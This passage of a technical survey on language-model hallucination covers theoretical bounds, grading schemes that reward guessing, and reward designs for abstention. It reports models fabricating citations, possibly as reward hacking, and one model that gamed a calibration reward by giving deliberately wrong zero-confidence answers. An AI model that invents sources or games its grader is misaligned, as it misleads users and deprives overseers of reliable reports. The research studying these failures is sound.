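A model that only repeats its training documents makes no false statements if those documents contain none, but it produces nothing new. The accuracy of new statements depends on how much a learner can infer from the training data about facts missing from them. If the learner can infer nothing about those facts, nearly every new statement is false. If the truth follows one of a known list of possible rules, a learner can eventually produce new statements that are all true.

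### Innovation

Das and Srivastava study the case without hints. They say a model innovates when it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability it gives them. If the training statements are all true, every false statement lies outside the data, so a model cannot hallucinate without innovating.

The converse needs two assumptions. The first is Kalai and Vempala's regularity assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second is that the source can produce at most K different facts. Let |U| be the number of unseen statements and q the probability that each one is true. The expected number of true unseen statements is q·|U|, which cannot exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. Any new statement the model can produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

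Das and Srivastava also bound how often such a model errs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ·|U|))

Suppose there are at most 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, and 20% of a model's output is new. With 99% probability, at least 19.998% of its output is false, so almost all of its new statements are false.

A second bound holds with probability 1 − K/|U|, or 99.9999% in this example, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at least 0.02%, the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, some of it must fall on false ones, because at most K are true. If it concentrates on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false.

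Neither bound requires calibration or weakens as the dataset grows. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This is correct for a fixed innovation rate, but more data can also lower that rate, because more of the model's output is then already in the corpus.

Innovation is an "almost characterization" of hallucination because innovation implies hallucination only with high probability over the sources that could have produced the data. A model that happened to match the true source would innovate without hallucinating. The theorem rules out a training method that reliably finds such a model from the data alone.

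The result depends heavily on the regularity assumption. If the assumption is weakened so that some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average, the probability that the guarantee fails rises to r·K/|U|. If a rule makes even one unseen statement certain, r must be at least |U|/K, and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore applies to facts such as what someone ate last Tuesday, but not to sums. It also gives no reason to expect the blue square to be false, because that world has only one unseen picture.

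Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on 2,350 short customer reviews, using models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. A person and four language models judged whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that failed this test closely tracked the share that were not in the training set. This is weak evidence about neural networks, because simple models with longer contexts copy more, which lowers both shares.

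### Generating from a list of candidates

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) assume that the learner has a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements of some kind.

An adversary secretly chooses the target language from the list and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each example, the learner outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown, and is not told whether it is valid. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to the target.

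Suppose the strings are numbers and the list has three candidates: all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 2, and the multiples of 3.

| Examples so far | Remaining candidates | New numbers certain to be valid |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 | All three | Multiples of 6, such as 18 |
| 6, 12, 8 | All numbers, multiples of 2 | Even numbers, such as 10 |
| 6, 12, 8, 7 | All numbers | Every number |

After two examples, the learner can output 18 without knowing which candidate is the target, because 18 belongs to all three. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of candidates, there is a fixed number of examples after which a learner can produce valid new strings forever. No fixed number is always enough to identify the target, because as long as the adversary shows only even numbers, the target could be the even numbers or all numbers.

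When the list of candidates is infinite, there may be no unseen string that belongs to every remaining candidate. In one of their examples, each candidate is a sequence of equally spaced numbers plus any finite set of extra numbers. All the numbers shown so far could be extras, so no new number is certain to be in the target. A learner can still succeed by taking the two largest numbers shown and adding the gap between them to the larger one. Suppose the target is 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on, plus the extras 2 and 50. After being shown 4 and 50, the learner outputs 96, which is wrong. Once the adversary has shown two numbers above 50 from the sequence, such as 52 and 58, every output is valid, although the learner cannot tell that it has stopped making errors.

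Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can succeed for every countable list, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step t, their method considers the first t candidates and discards any that lack one of the examples. It then keeps each remaining candidate that lies inside all the remaining ones before it, so each candidate it keeps lies inside the previous one. After enough examples, the target is always among those kept, so the innermost candidate lies inside the target or equals it. The learner outputs an unseen string from this innermost candidate.

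Arbitrary facts violate the condition that the list is countable. If there are infinitely many people and any of them could have any birthday, even an infinite list can't include every possible combination of birthdays. An adversary can choose each person's birthday after the learner has guessed, so no learner can succeed. Das and Srivastava's pessimistic result is therefore compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's optimistic one, which requires a countable list.

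### Covering the whole language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can end up producing strings from an ever smaller part of the target. They asked whether a learner could avoid errors and still cover the target well, a property called breadth.

With the three candidates above, a learner can do this by always guessing a smallest remaining candidate. It will eventually settle on the target, because for each wrong guess, the adversary must at some point show a number that rules it out. The learner can then produce every unseen number in the target and nothing else.

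When the list of possible targets is infinite, it can be impossible for a learner to eventually be able to produce all the unseen items in the target and no others. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) uses a list that contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the set of integers from i upwards. Producing only valid numbers is still easy with this list, because any unseen number above the smallest example is in the target.

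The adversary can defeat any such learner. It shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the set of numbers the learner could produce is exactly the non-negative integers not yet shown. This must happen eventually, because the target might be the non-negative integers. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner's set is exactly the integers from −1 upwards not yet shown. It repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. Over the whole run it shows every integer, so the target is the set of all integers. But at infinitely many steps, the learner's set has excluded infinitely many valid numbers.

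In an earlier paper, *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved a version of this conflict for examples drawn at random. If no learner can identify the target from a given list, then no model that writes token by token, including a large language model, is guaranteed to achieve both validity and full breadth as the training set grows. Their later paper removed the restriction on the type of model and showed that full breadth without errors is possible exactly when a learner can identify the target.

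The task is somewhat easier if the learner is allowed to miss a finite number of strings. It becomes possible for a list that contains the set of all natural numbers and every set that lacks just one of them, but it remains impossible for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

Under the strict definition used in these theorems, a model hallucinates if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable. An ordinary language model gives every string some probability unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens, so it has full breadth and hallucinates from the start. The theorems do not show how often it produces invalid strings.

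Kalavasis and colleagues also found that negative examples, strings marked as invalid, remove the conflict for every countable list. In the integer example, learning that −6 is invalid rules out the set of all integers and every set that starts at −6 or below. They see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback. That support is limited because the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of correct labels, while human raters check a small sample of outputs and make mistakes.

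### Breadth over an endless run

The conflict looks much less severe if breadth includes everything a learner ever produces. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) list the target's strings in a fixed order and measure the share of the first N strings that the learner ever produces. They prove that one learner can eventually avoid all errors and still cover at least half of any target in the long run. Their earlier method guaranteed only one eighth.

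No method can guarantee credit for more than half of the target's strings. The learner gets no credit for strings that the adversary shows first, and the adversary can show about half of them first even if the learner knows the target. By this measure, a learner that doesn't know the target can do as well in the worst case as one that does.

This is consistent with the results of Kalavasis and colleagues, who require the learner to cover the target at a single moment. Kleinberg and Wei's learner keeps receiving examples and can fill gaps later. A language model normally finishes training before people use it, so the single-moment requirement is closer to practice.

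A learner with an overall share of one half can also leave large gaps. In the integer example, suppose the adversary shows 0, −1, −2 and so on, occasionally adding a positive number that the learner has already produced. A cautious learner produces 1, 2, 3 and so on, which covers half of the integers but includes no negative ones.

The learner can do better by guessing one number below the smallest example whenever the adversary shows a new smallest number. If the target has a smallest member, the adversary can show a new smallest number only finitely many times, so the learner makes only finitely many errors. If the target is all the integers, these guesses are always valid.

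Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, require good coverage in every large enough region. For some lists, even the best learner cannot guarantee any positive share by this measure. When the strings lie along a line, one learner can achieve the best possible guarantee for every target at once. In two or more dimensions, as when a program represents texts as points in space, the best learner for one target may have to do worse on another, so designers must choose which targets to favour.

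### Whether more errors allow more breadth

In *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) let a learner make errors forever, as long as the share of errors tends to zero. This helps when the adversary permanently withholds most of the language. If the adversary shows only 1% of the language, Kleinberg and Wei guarantee that an eventually error-free learner can cover about half a percent of it, while a learner whose errors become increasingly rare can cover 99%.

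The method mixes safe outputs with exploratory guesses, which can be rare. For example, a learner that guesses only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 guesses in the first million steps. Its errors are therefore very rare, but over an endless run it can try every possible string. The measure of coverage counts a string no matter how late it appears, so the mathematical gain has little bearing on a model that people use for a limited time.

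Allowing a learner more errors does not always increase its breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study collections of languages that are too large to list. They construct one collection for which a learner can eventually avoid all errors, but it covers only a vanishing share of the target language, however much it hallucinates. For other collections, every learner must make errors at some fixed rate, and in one case an adversary can prevent any learner from ever producing a correct string.

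### From ideal learners to trained networks

None of these theorems describes how a neural network learns. The ideal learner has a list of candidates that includes the truth, can reason about every candidate, and remembers every example. A network has no such list, and although its inductive bias favours some rules over others, nothing guarantees that the true rule is among those it favours.

Limited memory can make a learner fail even when the list of possible languages is short. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs about generation in the limit, includes a three-language example from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) on which a learner that remembers only its previous guess cannot succeed. The library uses the same languages to study what happens when a learner's own outputs return as examples, as they do when models train on text from other models.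 In this setting, if each guess must be one of the listed languages, no deterministic learner can be sure of success, even with unlimited memory.

Ordinary training also does not train a network to be as cautious as the ideal learner. After seeing 6 and 12, the ideal learner outputs only multiples of 6, but the cross-entropy loss favours giving some probability to 7 as well, because 7 might appear later in the training text. The theorems set no general limit on how many examples a learner needs from an infinite list, so we cannot use them to tell whether a given network has seen enough.

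Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested how trained networks extend what they have learned. They further trained five language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about invented people. For 20% of the people, the training data included two facts, such as a city and a language. For the rest, it included only the first, and they tested whether the models could supply the second.

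In one dataset the pairs reflected a real relationship, such as people in Paris speaking French. In the other four the pairs were arbitrary, such as a person's sport and a type of music. The researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave each one and recorded the position of the answer that fit the pattern, with 0 for first place.

| Model | Real city–language pairs | False city–language pairs | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
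|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism produces valid inferences when two facts are causally related and hallucinations when they are not. The results for real pairs are clear, although the models probably knew those regularities already. The results for arbitrary pairs are mixed. Five of the ten possible answers were of the right type, so a model that had learned only to name a colour, and not which one, would score 2 on average. Half of the 20 scores are below 1, which suggests that the models learned the pattern, but several are close to 2 or worse.

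Whether these inferences are hallucinations is also debatable. If everyone in the training data who plays a certain sport likes the same music, it is reasonable to expect the next player to like it too. Only knowledge from outside the dataset shows that the pattern is a coincidence.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a transformer with a single attention layer. The model learned to infer the second fact when it stored two of its weight matrices separately, but not when it stored their product as a single matrix, even though both versions compute their output by the same formula. The researchers attribute the difference to gradient descent, which favours a simpler product when the two matrices are separate. A simpler product links the two facts for new people too, whether or not the link is real.

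## Do language models guess because training rewards guessing?

The lower bounds on false statements apply to models before post-training. A post-trained chatbot could answer "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but many still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to the way developers grade chatbots. They compare chatbots to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns no points.

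### When guessing pays

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximises the expected score under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answers. The result also covers models that can search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

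A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let q be the probability that an answer is right, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

q − (1−q)·t/(1−t) = (q − t)/(1−t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.)

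| Probability of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1/365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

Some human exams deduct points for wrong answers, including entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests for language models do the same and state in each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. One model can then adapt to the stated penalty and do best at every threshold. When the penalty is hidden, no single model is best, because a model that answers more often does better if the penalty is small and one that abstains more often does better if it is large.

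Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to adopt the rule, including SWE-bench, which grades repairs to software. Separate hallucination tests exist, but they expect these to have little influence while the tests that developers compete on still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

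### What an accuracy score hides

In their post for lay readers, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures from 2025, and the others are derived from them.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right, among questions answered | 24% | 46% |
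| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model has higher accuracy, although it is wrong almost three times as often. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a 1-point penalty, both models score below a program that abstains on every question, so by that standard even the newer model guesses too much.

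In the position paper *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (November 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of leading models on SimpleQA at around 50%. They also cite a study in which such models hallucinated in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks, often with high confidence. Kalai and colleagues mention models that reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA, probably because those models could search the web.

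The comparison of the two OpenAI models illustrates the scoring problem but does not explain why o4-mini guesses. The models differ in many ways, and the post does not say which difference changed how often they guess. It also says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A benchmark score affects models' behavior only if developers choose or train models to raise it, and if training makes the models respond to that incentive.

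The link between grading and training is most direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of post-training. A program marks each answer right or wrong, and that grade is the reward, so training makes right answers more likely. Whether this leads models to guess in practice is an empirical question.

### Invented citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of the incentive in released models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. A made-up reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who doesn't check it, so a reward for well-sourced answers could teach a model to invent sources.

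Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of them concern well-known works, a third concern real works that few others cite, and a third have no real work as an answer. Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of three open-weight models taken before post-training, after fine-tuning on example answers, after preference training, and at the end.

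On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the end. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest on these questions, where a true citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it, but fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. With three more checkpoints, the rise on obscure works was if anything slightly less steep than on well-known ones. The second result is more informative because the larger design had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, compared with 73% for the original.

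Most of the rise had happened by the end of fine-tuning on example answers, when the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base model. They were 17 times those of the base model after preference training and at the end of training. Fine-tuning is more next-word training on a different set of texts, so it has no grade or reward. A model that learns from examples to write answers with references, but doesn't know the references, will tend to invent them. This can explain that part of the increase without a reward for guessing, although developers may have chosen the examples because graders liked them.

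In a second experiment, Naboulsi kept the models fixed and changed the prompt.

| | Plain question | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before post-training | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The request therefore raised fabrication by 47.8 points in post-trained models relative to base models, or by 41.5 points when all fifteen checkpoints are included. The drop in the base models is less informative than it looks, because they mostly did not follow the request. Across all prompts, the base version of one model, OLMo 2, cited something in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for its final version. In the fourth base model, added later, fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

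Post-trained models fabricated citations more often when the prompt asked for citations, and longer answers were not the main cause. As a control, Naboulsi asked for answers of similar length without mentioning sources. The models fabricated citations in 45% of these answers, 28 percentage points less often than when the prompt asked for citations. Under the originally registered checking procedure, the gap was 13 points. Answers with more citations are also more likely to count as fabricated, because one invented reference is enough. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for requesting them from 6.75 to 2.28 on the fifteen checkpoints.

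When another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell to 32%, from 68% for the plain question. So the models respond to a stated preference for caution without further training.

Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, without checking whether they existed. It scored the final version of OLMo 2 higher than the base version in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the advantage came almost entirely from citing more. A developer who rewarded answers for having sources, without checking them, would favour the models that fabricate more.

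This makes the incentive explanation plausible, but Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions more readily than base models, and a model that follows a request for sources without being able to check them will invent some, however it was rewarded. The absolute rates are also approximate, because a language model with web search judged most of the citations. In a check against Naboulsi's own labels, 78% of the citations it called fabricated were fabricated, and it caught 78% of the fabrications in the sample.

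### Changing the reward

To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to change the reward and hold the rest of the training fixed. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two small open-weight models and four sets of factual questions. In both versions of the training, a right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. An abstention earned −1 in one version and 0 in the other. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 8B, answering from memory. Abstentions are the remainder after right and wrong answers.

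| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model never abstained, and its error rate rose by 10 points. With the three-way reward, its share of right answers was about 6 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, and its share of wrong answers was 43 points lower. The pattern was the same for the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, whose error rate was 61.4% before training, 70.6% after the right-or-wrong reward and 12.9% after the three-way reward. This is the best direct evidence for the incentive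 argument, because the reward alone determined whether the models kept guessing.

The table also shows that reward is not the only cause of guessing. Fine-tuning on correct answers uses no reward, yet it produced the most errors. Its training examples always contain an answer, so the model learns to answer every question, including those it can't answer correctly. Training examples can also teach a model to abstain. For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right. This reduced errors, but it also reduced right answers by much more than the three-way reward did.

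A right-or-wrong reward can also reduce errors. When Llama could read retrieved documents, this reward lowered its error rate from 54.1% to 47.7% because the model became much better at finding the answer, even though it almost completely stopped abstaining. With the three-way reward, the error rate was 18.8%.

The three-way reward permits some of the remaining errors. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A larger penalty would raise that threshold. Without documents, Llama was right on 60% of the questions it answered, so its 20.5% error rate doesn't show that the reward failed to influence it.

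Other experiments support this. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B with a reward that favours admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer. The model had rarely abstained before. After training, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, mainly those it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

### Where the incentive fails to work

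A reward can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows sometimes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave two small models a reward for answering "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41.0% of the questions and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though its accuracy also fell somewhat. The same method failed on open-ended questions, where the model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were too few abstentions to reward.

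The opposite failure also occurred in the same experiments, where a reward of 0.3 made the other model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstain on every question. *KARL* (2026) traces a similar collapse to the way a common training algorithm, GRPO, compares answers. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training favours or discourages the response. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always have a positive advantage. Such groups are common early in training, so a model can learn to abstain on everything before it has found the answers it could have given.

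GRPO also explains why an early test of stated confidence targets failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics with a penalty of t/(1−t) for wrong answers. They drew a random threshold t for each training question and stated it in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The model became more cautious overall but did not adjust its caution to the threshold. It refused to answer too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. Wu and colleagues concluded that varying the threshold made the training signal too noisy.

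*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific fault: normalizing rewards within a group of responses can cancel an increase in the penalty for wrong answers. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, in a group with two right and two wrong responses, a confidence target of 0.5 gives rewards of 1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. At a target of 0.9, the penalty is nine times larger and the rewards are 1 and −9. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are still +1 and −1. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and the paper found that such groups were rare.

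To fix this, they stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, the advantages at a target of 0.9 then become +5 and −5. Very large penalties would now dominate training, so He and colleagues gradually shrink all the rewards at high targets. This multiplies the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one by the same factor, so the confidence at which answering becomes worthwhile doesn't change.

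They trained another version of Qwen3 4B in this way and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. If we treat the benchmarks as a single test, wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%. A copy trained by the earlier method behaved almost identically at every target.

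The incentive argument describes what a model would do if it maximised its score perfectly, and the first attempt shows that a real training run can be far from that. The reward was correct on paper, but the algorithm discarded the part that mattered. Better grading is therefore not enough if the training method can't pass it on to the model.

### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for stating it accurately, instead of giving it a threshold. Wu and colleagues derived such a reward from the penalty rule. If a model reports confidence c, only users with a threshold below c would accept its answer. Averaging a rescaled version of the penalty rule over all thresholds gives a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

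If a model reports confidence c in an answer that has probability q of being right, its expected reward is 2cq − c², which is largest when c equals q. With a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 if the model reports 0.3, but −0.27 if it reports 0.9. A model that reports its true chance of being right has an expected reward of q², so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

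Some rewards for honesty lack this second property. Suppose the model earns a point for a right answer plus a logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration. An honest model with a 30% chance of being right then scores −0.31 on average, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence scores 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) observed this in a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was nearly perfectly calibrated but never right. With a squared-error score, like the one Wu and colleagues derived, the model was right 34.4% of the time and still well calibrated.

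Wu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3 4B to report its confidence, and it learned more than the version that was given thresholds. Its training questions were all mathematical, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of 2025 that could answer far more of the questions correctly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' point that judging whether an answer is likely to be right can be easier for a small model than getting it right.

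Hu and colleagues write that rewarding models for expressing uncertainty reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model that had to be at least 90% accurate on the questions it answered reached only about 81%. It could have raised its accuracy by abstaining more often, but it would have lost right answers too unless it got better at identifying its wrong ones.

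## Do language models register internally what they do not know?

What a network computes before it answers partly determines how well training can teach it to abstain only when it would be wrong. If its internal state already distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't, and it still states a falsehood, missing knowledge explains why the answer is wrong but not why the model answered instead of abstaining.

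To find out whether a model registers what it does not know, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each token on the way to its output. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer will be wrong. But a probe can succeed by using information that the model does not use. Researchers can get better evidence that the model uses this information by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes.

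### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ·dⱼ

Here b is a constant, dⱼ is a direction and aⱼ is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any one token. Many directions correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic, and researchers call them features.

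The team asked Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature was active on "12 Angry Men", and another on the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

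To test whether the model uses these features, they asked the chat version of Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown names while adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller, 2-billion-parameter version decline to answer nearly every question. Preventing the network from writing in that direction made it decline far less often. When they added the "known" direction, the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had declined to discuss without this change.

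The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training seems to have attached refusals to a distinction the base model had already learned. This distinction is useful for next-word prediction because a model predicts best by favoring a specific fact after a familiar name and spreading probability over common possibilities after an unfamiliar one.

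The features also affect recall. Some parts of the network move facts from the position of a name to where the answer begins, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened this attention even when the name was known.

These interventions were about twice the size of the activations, so they may have put the network into states that never arise in normal use. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

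### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built attribution graphs, which trace how features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt. When the model continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". When a user asks the chatbot which sport he plays, it responds that it is sorry but can't find a record of him.

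The graph for the apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly.

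| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Strongly suppress "known answer" features | Eventually declines instead of naming a wrong paper |

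The third result did not fit the proposed mechanism. The last result is an error the model made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said that it could not confidently name a paper.

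The mechanism therefore seems to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the requested fact. In the Karpathy case, the model's familiarity with the name had weakened the warning, so the model had no accurate warning to override. This is a plausible cause of invented references attributed to real researchers, but the evidence is one natural error and a few prompts. The interventions also had to be strong, and the researchers concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

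### Warnings before a wrong answer

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal of wrong answers in cases where the chat model did answer. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B, the best feature just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it is more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time (chance is 50%). In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements that something is unknown, such as the cause of a fire.

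So the network contained a signal that its answer might be wrong, even though it still produced the answer, but the signal was weak. If the feature's activity followed two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, a threshold that caught 80% of the errors would also reject about half of the right answers.

Probes that combine many activations can do better. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations taken from Qwen3.5 models just before they answered multiple-choice questions. Among the instruction-tuned models, the AUROC rose from 0.64 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.84 at 9 billion. It was also 0.84 for the 9-billion-parameter base model, which is further evidence that much of the signal exists before post-training.

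Some of these signals have no part in causing an error. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, identifies features in Llama 3.1 8B that become active only during or after the false words, too late to prevent them. Another feature becomes active before the model writes a false number or time, and changing this feature changes what the model writes.

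Developers can still use an internal signal that does not affect the model's output. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains probes to detect invented entities while a model is writing and to grade its corrections and retractions. The variance filter for image models works similarly.

### Probability on the right answer

A model's output probabilities can also favor the right answer when its text gives a wrong one. Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of the first tokens of every accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens "Saint", "C" and "St" have probabilities of 0.24, 0.13 and 0.12, and other forms bring the total to 0.50. The most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.31, so the program picks it and gives a wrong answer.

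They call an error a commitment failure if this total is at least 0.2. They tested nine instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) on 3,000 short factual questions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | Those with a wrong first token, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
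| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |
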